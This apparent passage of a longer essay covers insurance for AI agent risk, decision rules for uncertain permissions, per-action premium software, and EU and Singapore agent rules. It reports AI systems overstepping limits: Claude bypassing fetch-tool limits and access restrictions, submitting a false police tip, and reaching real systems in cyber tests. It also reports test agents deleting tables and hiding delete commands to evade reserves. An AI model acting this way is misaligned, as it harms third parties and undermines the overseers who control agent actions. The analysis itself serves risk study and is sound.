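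Hardly any company would pay $810 to avoid an expected loss of $10. A large insurer could charge less, because the same reserve can also stand behind its hurricane policies, and a hurricane and a model failure will rarely happen in the same year. But the insurer still has to know how much of its business depends on one model. According to Trout and colleagues, three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at a model provider for now, as currently uninsurable. (Trout works for a company that insures AI.)

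Most insurers haven't gone that far. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that they are mostly clarifying how existing cyber policies apply to AI. QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many organisations.

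Other kinds of policy are changing faster. In January, Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The newsletter also reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but can't price a model failure that produces thousands of claims at once. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, objects to blanket AI exclusions and warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

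I think a narrow exclusion is better than a broad one, since ordinary independent mistakes can be insured for about the $15 premium. But a narrow exclusion still leaves clients uncovered for the losses they can't prevent by choosing their own permissions carefully. It also makes disputes likely over whether a bad purchase came from the model, the client's instructions or a false price alert.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found no product that publicly offers to cover the combined losses when one model's failure hits many clients. An individual client might still have a valid claim under an ordinary policy, since the study used public descriptions, not the contracts. Clients can't count on the model providers to pay either, because providers accept only narrow liability for what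 others do with their models.

Insurers also have trouble seeing how their clients are connected. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) summarises a November 2026 study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, which distinguishes two dangers. The first is that products from different suppliers may depend on the same model or cloud service, so one outage stops them all. The second is that the products may all keep running but make the same bad decision because they were trained on similar data. An insurer can look for the first danger by asking clients which models their suppliers use, but a list of suppliers won't reveal the second. The study is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and doesn't estimate how often either problem happens or what it would cost.

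CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't cover, modelled on the American law that shares out the cost of nuclear accidents. The public would become the final insurer, and if the scheme charged too little, companies would have less reason to limit what their agents can do. Leung and colleagues rate a federal backstop as the option most likely to encourage carelessness, and say it would need deductibles and rules against free-riding.

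They expect insurers to start with something simpler, such as capping what a policy pays when a model provider caused the loss. Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, are further off because nobody has agreed on which event should count. An outage at a model provider would be easy to verify, but a bond that paid out only after an outage would not help companies whose purchasing agents had all kept working and bought the wrong parts.

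## Anthropic's suspension of live internet access, October 2026: deciding by the worst case

In October 2026, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models, much as an insurer can decline a risk whose probability it can't estimate. The harm Anthropic had found was small, but about two months passed before anyone detected and reported one of the cases. A company that notices mistakes late can't tell how often worse ones happen.

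### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

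In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the tip Claude submitted, in which it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the site contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

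The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the damage done, but in Philadelphia a spam filter limited the damage, rather than anything Anthropic did. If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. An estimate of the loss, *L*, should include those outcomes too.

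### The suspension and its reasons

Anthropic said it would keep live access off until it confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. It set no date, and it is unclear whether the company has since restored access. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task, and says it is changing its training to make this rarer. Neither the condition for restoring access nor the training change is a formal decision rule.

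*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude did these things both in tests and in Anthropic's internal use, but the company cut off access only for the tests.

Anthropic had taken a narrower step before. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It probably wouldn't have caught the false tip, because Claude was supposed to have web access in that test and used an ordinary form.

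Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that the search had missed some. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further case as severe.

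The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately connected its test to the internet. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

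These figures imply very different values of the probability, *p*. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, while nine in 43 is about 1 in 5. Neither rate fits an ordinary web test. The first includes all the transcripts, though only 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access, and the second comes from the institute's hacking tests, which ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The expected-loss rule needs a single probability, which these figures don't provide.

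### Three rules for an unknown probability

Suppose a permission is worth $100,000 a year to a company but could cause a $10 million loss. The company gets the $100,000 whether or not the loss happens.

| | No disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | +$100,000 | −$9,900,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Under the expected-loss rule, the company should grant the permission if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 percent, but it doesn't know whether the chance is that low.

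The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in the 1940s, a rule that doesn't require probabilities. Under it, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of granting access is a loss of $9.9 million and the worst outcome of refusing it is no loss, so the company refuses.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed comparing regrets instead. Regret is the gap between what you got and what the best option would have given you in the same circumstances. Under minimax regret, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The company's regret is $9.9 million if it grants the permission and the disaster happens, and $100,000 if it refuses and nothing would have gone wrong. With only these two options, the company again refuses.

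The answer changes if the company can grant a share *s* of the work, and if benefit and damage both grow in proportion to that share. Its regret is then

no disaster: (1 − *s*) × $100,000

disaster: *s* × $9,900,000

A larger share lowers one regret and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at *s* = 0.01. The company should therefore give the agent 1 percent of the work. The economist Charles Manski has defended similar splits in medicine, where doctors can give an untested treatment to some patients and the established one to others.

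The advantage is tiny for this permission, because the largest regret falls only from $100,000 to $99,000. It is also doubtful that damage shrinks in proportion to the agent's share of the work, since an agent that handles 1 percent of a database's records may hold a token that can delete all of them, as Jer Crane's agent did. If the damage stays at $10 million however little work the agent does, the company should refuse the permission entirely.

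Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a less extreme rule in 1989. The decider starts from a set of plausible probabilities, works out each option's lowest expected value over that set, and picks the option for which this is highest. If the yearly chance of disaster could be as high as 2 percent, the lowest expected value of granting is

$100,000 − 0.02 × $10,000,000 = −$100,000

and the company refuses. If the chance is at most 0.5 percent, the lowest value is +$50,000 and the company grants. In a case this simple, the rule is just the expected-loss rule with the highest plausible value of *p*.

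Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg had described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win a prize on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for black explains both choices, but a range does. There might be no black balls, so a bet on black might have no chance of winning, while "black or yellow" is certain to cover 60 of the 90 balls.

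### Which rule would justify the suspension?

Maximin would justify switching off live access, but a company that followed it would also have to keep its customers' agents off the web. The company wouldn't restore access just because its monitoring had improved, since monitoring can't make a disaster impossible.

Worst-case expected value fits the decision better. When detection is late, the highest plausible probability stays very high. Reliable monitoring would lower it, which explains why access should return once the monitoring works. Monitoring that catches an action early also lowers *L*, because someone can withdraw a false tip before a detective acts on it.

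But ordinary expected value could lead to the same decision. In the example, a company that thought 0.5 and 2 percent equally likely would use the average, 1.25 percent, and refuse because that is above the 1 percent limit. The value of waiting is another reason to suspend access, because a suspension is easy to reverse and Anthropic expects to learn something during it. So we can't tell from the decision which rule, if any, Anthropic had in mind.

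Anthropic could have let Claude read live pages and blocked it only from submitting forms, which might have stopped the false tip. But Claude had already found ways around the limits on its fetch tool, and a partial ban would have relied on the same kind of restriction.

### Objections and replies

Critics of maximin usually complain that it leads to paralysis. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago, where they would have to fly. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should take the dull job, however unlikely the crash. Similarly, if the permission above were worth $9 million a year, its worst outcome would still be a loss of $1 million. The company would have to refuse the permission even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion.

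This doesn't count against worst-case expected value. Under that rule, the company would grant the $9 million permission if it were certain that the chance was below 90 percent. Maximin is easier to defend when it applies only to a narrow category of actions with little benefit. Claude Code's hard deny on leaking secrets works roughly this way.

Another objection is that maximin's answer depends on which outcomes people think to list. Suppose the company remembers that an employee doing the work by hand could also destroy the database. The worst outcome of refusing is now a loss of $10 million, while the worst outcome of granting is still a loss of $9.9 million. Under maximin, the company should then grant the permission, even if the agent is a hundred times as likely as the employee to destroy the database. People do leave things off lists, as Anthropic did when it left forms out of its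 instructions.

Minimax regret has a related fault, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose granting a permission gains $100,000 if the agent is sound and loses $80,000 if it is faulty, while refusing gives nothing either way. The largest possible regret is $80,000 for granting and $100,000 for refusing, so the company should grant the permission. Then a consultant offers a deal that loses $200,000 if the agent is sound and gains $50,000 if it is faulty. The company shouldn't take the deal, because its largest possible regret is $300,000. But the offer raises the regret of granting permission to a faulty agent from $80,000 to $130,000, which is more than the $100,000 for refusing. The company should now refuse the permission because of a deal it has turned down.

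Worst-case expected value depends instead on the range of probabilities chosen. Someone who wants the permission refused can raise the top of the range from 0.5 to 2 percent. A defender can reply that the expected-loss rule needs one exact number, which is even easier to choose to get the desired result, and that a range at least shows the disagreement. Evidence can narrow the range, but as slowly as for permission B. Bringing the upper limit below 1 percent a year, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 300 years of use without a disaster.

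A worst-case rule can lead people to overlook the drawbacks of refusing a permission, a complaint that critics also make about the precautionary principle. Anthropic's suspension has such a drawback, because tests on recorded copies of websites may miss what Claude does on live ones, and customers might then be the first to discover it.

The remedy is to include that cost in the comparison. Suppose that without live tests there is a 3 percent chance that a fault reaches customers and costs $10 million, and that live tests would prevent this. Refusing has an expected loss of $300,000. Granting live access has an expected loss of at most $100,000, even if the chance of disaster during the tests is 2 percent. Under worst-case expected value, the company should now allow the tests. All three rules can account for the cost of refusing, but only if someone includes it.

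### A premium for each action

The same question comes up in insurance on a smaller scale. Trout and colleagues write that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary business policies that don't price it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging a premium for every action with outside effects before it runs.

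The calculation compares the action with its safe default, such as drafting a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, or recording a proposal instead of deleting a database table. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that a company can't see the price first and then pick whichever default makes it lowest.

The premium is the risk of acting minus the risk of the safe default, calculated under each plausible model of the world. The insurer uses the model in which this difference is largest, and charges nothing if it is never positive. For a $50,000 invoice, the figures might look like this:

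| Model of the world | Risk of paying | Risk of drafting for approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud is rare, approver is careful | $300 | $40 | $260 |
| Fraud is common, approver is careful | $1,000 | $150 | $850 |
| Fraud is common, approver is careless | $1,000 | $900 | $100 |

The premium is $850. The bottom row has the highest risks, but paying directly adds little to them because a careless approver would let most frauds through anyway. The premium is highest when the agent bypasses a check that would have worked.

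Subtracting the risk of the default also partly addresses the complaint about refusal. If an agent asks to install an urgent security update, doing nothing may be riskier under every model, in which case the premium is zero.

"Risk" here can mean the expected loss, but Chen mainly uses a measure that gives large losses extra weight:

risk = (1/γ) × ln(E[e^(γ × loss)])

where a larger γ means more caution. With γ set to 1 divided by $10 million, and a safe default that costs nothing, the premium is about $10 for permission A and $17 for permission B, although both have an expected loss of $10. A company that gains $12 per use would buy cover for A but not for B. The measure is also time-consistent, meaning that if one plan is certain to look at least as risky as another tomorrow, it looks at least as risky today.

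### When irreversible authority costs more

Chen proves that the premium is above zero when an action meets three conditions under at least one plausible model:

- Acting never turns out better than the safe default, and has some chance of turning out worse by at least a given amount.
- Nothing anyone does later can close that gap.
- The risk measure registers the difference.

The paper's term "irreversible authority premium" overstates the result. The theorem gives irreversible harm no extra weight beyond its residual loss, because an ordinary expected loss with one known probability also meets the theorem's conditions. Any extra caution comes from using the worst-case model and a risk measure that weighs large losses more heavily.

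Permitting an action with a positive premium doesn't always raise total capital, the money that must be held to back the agent. Chen defines total capital as the highest risk of any single permitted action under any plausible model. For invoice payments, the highest risk is $1,000. If the agent can already make transfers with a risk of $3,000, adding invoice payments leaves total capital at $3,000. If its riskiest permitted action was drafting payments, with a risk of $900, total capital rises to $1,000. The insurer should charge the $850 premium in both cases.

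Total capital in this sense covers the worst single action rather than a year of payments. For a series of actions, Chen adds a budget that shrinks with each action, similar to Mohammadi's shared account.

### Testing the premiums

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) implements this in working software. The AI model has no passwords and can only propose actions. The software sorts each proposal into one of seven classes, quotes a cautious price and sets that amount aside from the budget. It then issues a token that works only for that action and only if the data hasn't changed since the quote. If the budget is too small, the software carries out the safe default instead.

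| Class of action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Reading | None needed, runs free of charge |
| Adding a record | None needed, runs free of charge |
| Small payment | None needed, runs free of charge |
| Changing existing data | Record what would change |
| Destroying data | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Draft for a person's approval |
| Committing to an outsider | Pass to a person |

The most informative test simulates five customer-service cases, such as an ordinary refund and a suspicious one. Its losses include a penalty for wrongly turning a customer away. "Authority" is the share of proposed actions that ran, weighted by how consequential they were.

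| Control | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the fixed cap, with about half the loss. This result is encouraging, but it comes from five invented cases. The smallest budget in the table also had the smallest loss, so the penalty for turning customers away was too low to outweigh the losses avoided by heavy refusal.

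Chen then compared four settings by the budget needed to release half the authority. It was 289 for the refunds, 576 for recorded retail tasks, 1,014 for airline tasks and 6,457 for database work. (One passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but it also reports that 8,000 released 55 percent, which supports the lower number.)

Chen attributes this order to how hard each setting's worst actions are to undo. A simpler explanation is that some settings have much higher prices. If we divide each figure by the average cost of allowing everything in that setting, the order changes. Retail is highest at 1.44, followed by airlines at 0.98, databases at 0.67 and refunds at 0.56.

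In a live test, three models worked on a real database. In one task, they might be tempted to delete a table that looked unused but wasn't, which would cost $1,350. In the other, they might delete rows wrongly marked as stale, which would cost $700. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. This was almost guaranteed, since deleting the table counted as about 6,359 against that budget. Deletion was a mistake in both tasks, so a program that refused every deletion would have scored just as well.

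The larger budget of 6,500 was enough to cover deleting the table. The two OpenAI models deleted it in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did in two of five. The budget therefore gave complete protection when it was too small to cover the deletion, and none when it was large enough. Chen claims only that the premiums keep spending within a budget, not that they make an agent safer overall. An agent whose budget rules out one action may choose a worse one elsewhere, or do nothing useful if no safer substitute exists.

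Tests of deliberate evasion revealed two loopholes. An agent could replace a $500 refund, which needed a reserve of 675, with ten $50 coupons, which needed none. It could also hide a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose tool, which cut the required reserve from 1,000 to 230. Chen closed the first loophole by adding up small payments to the same customer before any of them runs, and the second by basing the reserve on the hidden command itself.

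The software can't price an action that doesn't pass through it, so an agent that used a stray token, as the one at PocketOS did, would pay no premium.

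## The EU AI Act and Singapore's agent framework: precaution in written rules

In most of the cases so far, a company or its engineers chose the decision rule. Governments also write rules for AI, and two documents show how they treat irreversible harm. The EU's AI Act is a binding law on AI systems of every kind. Singapore's framework for agents is only guidance, but it deals directly with permissions. Both partly follow the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved it likely.

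### Risk, reversibility and bans in the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, delaying some duties and adding new bans. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the resulting text.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This resembles expected loss, but the definition doesn't require multiplying the two. A regulator could therefore rate permission B as riskier than permission A, even though their expected losses are equal.

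The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, many of which are on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. The European Commission can add a use to the list if it falls in an area the list already covers and is at least as risky as the uses already there. Article 7 gives eleven factors for judging this but doesn't assign them weights. One is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Others include how far the system acts on its own, how many people it could harm, and how large and likely its benefits are.

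When the Commission considers reversibility, it may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a university's AI wrongly rejects an applicant in a way that infringes their rights, and staff correct the mistake the next day. The residual loss is small, but the Commission still could not treat the outcome as easily reversible. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi's registry doesn't let companies lower the rating of a disclosure to outsiders.

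This gives irreversibility more weight than residual loss would justify. A practical defence is that the Commission can't check every company's promise to fix its mistakes, and many victims never learn that they have grounds to complain. There is also a moral defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes special concern for health, the environment and future generations as one motive for precaution, separate from any theory of rational choice.

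Elsewhere in the Act, irreversibility narrows a rule. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts by itself as a "serious incident" only if it is serious and irreversible. A two-day power cut that engineers fully repaired might therefore not count, though it would if it seriously harmed people or property.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices outright, such as building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The ban applies even if a database's benefit exceeds its expected loss. Other bans involve some weighing. The ban on manipulative techniques covers only those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Police may use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, but they must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they didn't use it. None of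 the bans depends on whether the harm is reversible.

### What the Act requires, and when

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the delay to the high-risk duties first among the changes that companies should note. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, and the duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| General start date for the rest of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
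| New bans on AI for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses on the list | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

Under the EU AI Act, whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what a company uses it for, not on what its permissions allow. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if it can only read files, while an agent that can erase a shop's customer database normally isn't.

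Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to remove or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Somebody must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't make acceptability depend on the system's benefit, so it isn't the expected-loss rule.

People must also be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. The company using it must assign competent people to do this, monitor the system, and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems a stop button may be enough, although stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done,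 such as sending an email.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) applies much more directly to everyday decisions about permissions. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital industries, published it in January. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, presents it as guidance. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June.

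The framework treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and counts reversibility towards impact. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting can easily reschedule it, but one that emails outsiders can't take the message back. The May version adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as when an agent agrees to a sale. It also tells companies to assess risk against benefits, a comparison missing from the same passage in the January version.

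IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and preventing users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves. In May, IMDA added that permissions should generally expire after a set time or session, and that companies should prefer limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt. Both additions would have helped at PocketOS, where the agent found an old token and broke written rules that no software enforced.

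Human approval is mainly for significant steps. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that may need approval are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The May version adds that the software should refuse by default if the supervisor is unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

Because reviewers get tired, IMDA suggests tracking how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rate of rejections and changes may mean that they are approving everything without reading it, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. To tell the difference, a company could plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did when it tested how well people review commands.

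### How companies apply it

Dayos, a business software company and the subject of one of IMDA's case studies, scores each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
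| 2 | 30% | Correcting connections between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

The system is simple enough to use, but its ratings depend on what people think an action changes. Dayos counts everything in tier 1 as reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent wrongly granted, but if the agent let someone see their colleagues' salaries, that person will still know them after the audit. Payroll access therefore probably doesn't belong in tier 1, though printer access might.

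Tencent's coding agent, another case study, lets a user's approval to run a shell command be permanent for a project, while approval to edit files lasts for one session. A shell command can do far more irreversible damage than an edit, so if reversibility were the only criterion, the two durations would be swapped. Tencent reduces the danger by asking the user again if its monitoring flags a previously approved type of command as suspicious.

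### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. The UN's World Charter for Nature in 1982 was apparently the first international document to recognise it, according to *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003). Under the Charter, an activity "should not proceed" if people don't fully understand its possible harms.

The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and bars governments from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse for delaying "cost-effective measures". Governments can still reject a measure that costs too much. Read literally, the "or" means the declaration covers permanent damage even when it isn't serious, though the cost-effectiveness requirement would rule out spending much to prevent it.

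Philosophers often call the Rio wording a weak form of the principle. Under a strong form, uncertainty is itself a reason to take precautions, and the person proposing an activity may have to prove it safe. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists and activists, puts the burden of proof on that person instead of the public.

When evidence is scarce, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an agent has made 3,000 test deletions without a mistake, and its company will accept an error rate of up to 1 in 10,000. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 1 in 1,000. The team that wants the permission can't show that the rate is low enough, and the security team can't show that it is too high. The agent therefore gets the permission only if the burden falls on the security team. The expected-loss rule avoids this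 problem by using the best available estimate, however weak.

### When the worst case should decide

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to define when a precautionary rule should take the form of maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adapted conditions from John Rawls:

- The decider has no reliable probabilities.
- The decider cares little about what could be gained beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
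- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, not just imaginable.

These conditions answer much of the complaint that maximin leads to paralysis. Someone deciding whether to fly to Chicago for a far better job cares about getting it and has good statistics on plane crashes, so maximin doesn't apply. But the conditions leave the hardest judgements open, such as what counts as unacceptable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures the many precautions people take. Its examples come from navigation, where precautions don't fit on one scale from weak to strong.

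Gardiner's rule also stops applying once good probabilities are available. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead defends precaution on the ground that worse outcomes can deserve extra attention even when their probabilities are known exactly. On that view, a company could refuse permission B even if it knew the exact chance of the $10 million loss.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) distinguishes two reasons for precaution that people often confuse. First, if a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. This is the same value of waiting as in the wilderness valley example, and the option can cost too much. Second, if a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst cases.

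### Does the principle forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing. If a country bans nuclear power because of its dangers, it may burn more coal, which is also dangerous. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts the weak form as sensible, so his objection doesn't apply to the Rio wording.

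The same thing can happen with an agent that deletes customer records. Refusing the permission has its own risk, because a company that keeps old records has more to lose if hackers break in. EU data protection law also often lets customers require a company to delete their data, normally within a month. If the security team refuses to let the agent delete anything until someone proves that deletion is safe, the privacy team can demand the same proof for keeping the records.

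The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He examined a rule under which people must always prefer the option less likely to end in disaster, if the possible disasters are equally bad. He proved that this rule is inconsistent with three conditions that many decision theorists accept:

- People can rank all their options in a consistent order.
- They don't prefer an option whose outcome is no better than another's whatever happens.
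- A small enough change in the chance of disaster can be exactly balanced by a change in the chances of better and worse ordinary outcomes.

The precautionary rule conflicts with the balancing condition. Suppose a permission saves $12 but adds a small chance of disaster. Under the balancing condition, the saving should exactly make up for the danger at some probability, perhaps one in a trillion. The precautionary rule doesn't allow this, because it holds that no saving can make up for an added chance of disaster, however small.

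*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends Peterson's result to decisions that lack exact probabilities or involve values people can't rank on a single scale. Real decisions often have these features, so the extension leaves much less room to argue that the proof doesn't apply to them.

The proof is a good reason to reject a policy of always minimising the chance of permanent loss, whatever else is lost. It is a much weaker argument against actual regulations, because the Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, Article 7 of the AI Act includes benefits among its factors, and IMDA tells companies to compare risks with benefits.

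### Steel's reply: apply the same standard to the precaution

The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by adding proportionality. People first settle how much evidence of harm is enough to justify a precaution, and how bad the harm must be. They then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If the precaution could cause harm that meets the standard, people can't use the principle to justify it. Among the precautions that pass, they should choose the least costly.

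Suppose a company requires a precaution against any danger that could cost $10,000 and has already happened to a similar business. An agent that wrongly deletes customer records meets that standard. A complete ban on deleting records may create another danger that meets it, because other businesses have paid fines for keeping data too long. A seven-day delay before deletion becomes permanent probably avoids both dangers, since staff can recover the records during that week and the company can still meet a one-month deletion deadline. Even if a longer delay and extra reviewers would also avoid both, the company should choose the seven-day delay if it is cheaper.

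Steel's test removes the contradiction, but the result depends on how much evidence of harm people require. If any imaginable harm is enough, almost every precaution fails the test, but if people require near-certainty, hardly any danger justifies a precaution.

### A defence based on learning

In 2000, the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked whether the prospect of scientific progress justifies acting more carefully today. In their model, people benefit from an activity that adds to a lasting stock of pollution, and they learn more about the damage before deciding how much to pollute later.

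Better information has two opposite effects. People who will soon know more can manage the danger better, so polluting today is less of a worry. But their later choices will also vary more with the news, so they may want to keep more in reserve in case it is bad. For a standard family of utility curves, people should pollute less today if

*P* > 2*A*

where *A* is absolute risk aversion, or how strongly they dislike uncertainty, and *P* is prudence, or how strongly uncertainty makes them save for the future. If *u* is utility, then *A* = −*u*″/*u*′ and *P* = −*u*‴/*u*″, with each mark standing for one more derivative.

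The three utility curves that gave different values for avoiding permission B's risk also give different answers here, where *c* is the amount people have to spend:

| Utility | *A* | *P* | Effect of expecting better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *c* | 0.5/*c* | 1.5/*c* | More caution today |
| Logarithm of *c* | 1/*c* | 2/*c* | No change |
| Minus one divided by *c* | 2/*c* | 3/*c* | Less caution today |

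The most risk-averse of the three curves therefore gives the least support for extra precaution. People with that curve are still careful, but they gain so much from being able to manage the danger later that they have less reason to hold back now.

This defends the principle, but only under certain conditions. Like Epstein's result, it matters most when a company is deciding how much an agent may do, rather than whether to grant an irreversible permission.

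### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose a furniture shop with customers in Germany and Singapore uses an agent for customer service. The agent asks for permission to email customers without review and to delete the records of people who haven't bought anything for five years.

The AI Act bans neither action, and neither makes the agent high-risk, so the shop wouldn't need human approval for them even after December 2027. The shop must support its staff's understanding of AI, and the agent's developer must design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The July amendments didn't delay the developer's duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. EU data protection law matters more for the deletions, since accidentally destroying personal data can count as a breach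 that the shop has to report.

If the shop also let the agent reject job applicants by email, the EU AI Act would normally classify that use as high-risk, because the agent would be helping to decide who gets a job. The emails would be just as irreversible as before.

IMDA's guidance leads to a stricter answer, because it lists both emailing and permanent deletion as examples of irreversible actions that may need approval. Under another condition, which the shop could easily overlook, customer-service staff who can't delete records themselves shouldn't be able to let the agent delete them.

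Requiring approval for both actions could still be a mistake. Suppose a reviewer earns $40 an hour and takes 30 seconds to check an email, which costs about 33 cents. If 1 email in 2,000 causes a $400 loss, the expected loss is 20 cents per email, so review would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer caught every mistake. Now suppose the agent deletes one batch of old records a month, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake that costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200 per batch. A 15-minute review costs $10 and prevents $100 of expected loss even if it catches only half the mistakes.

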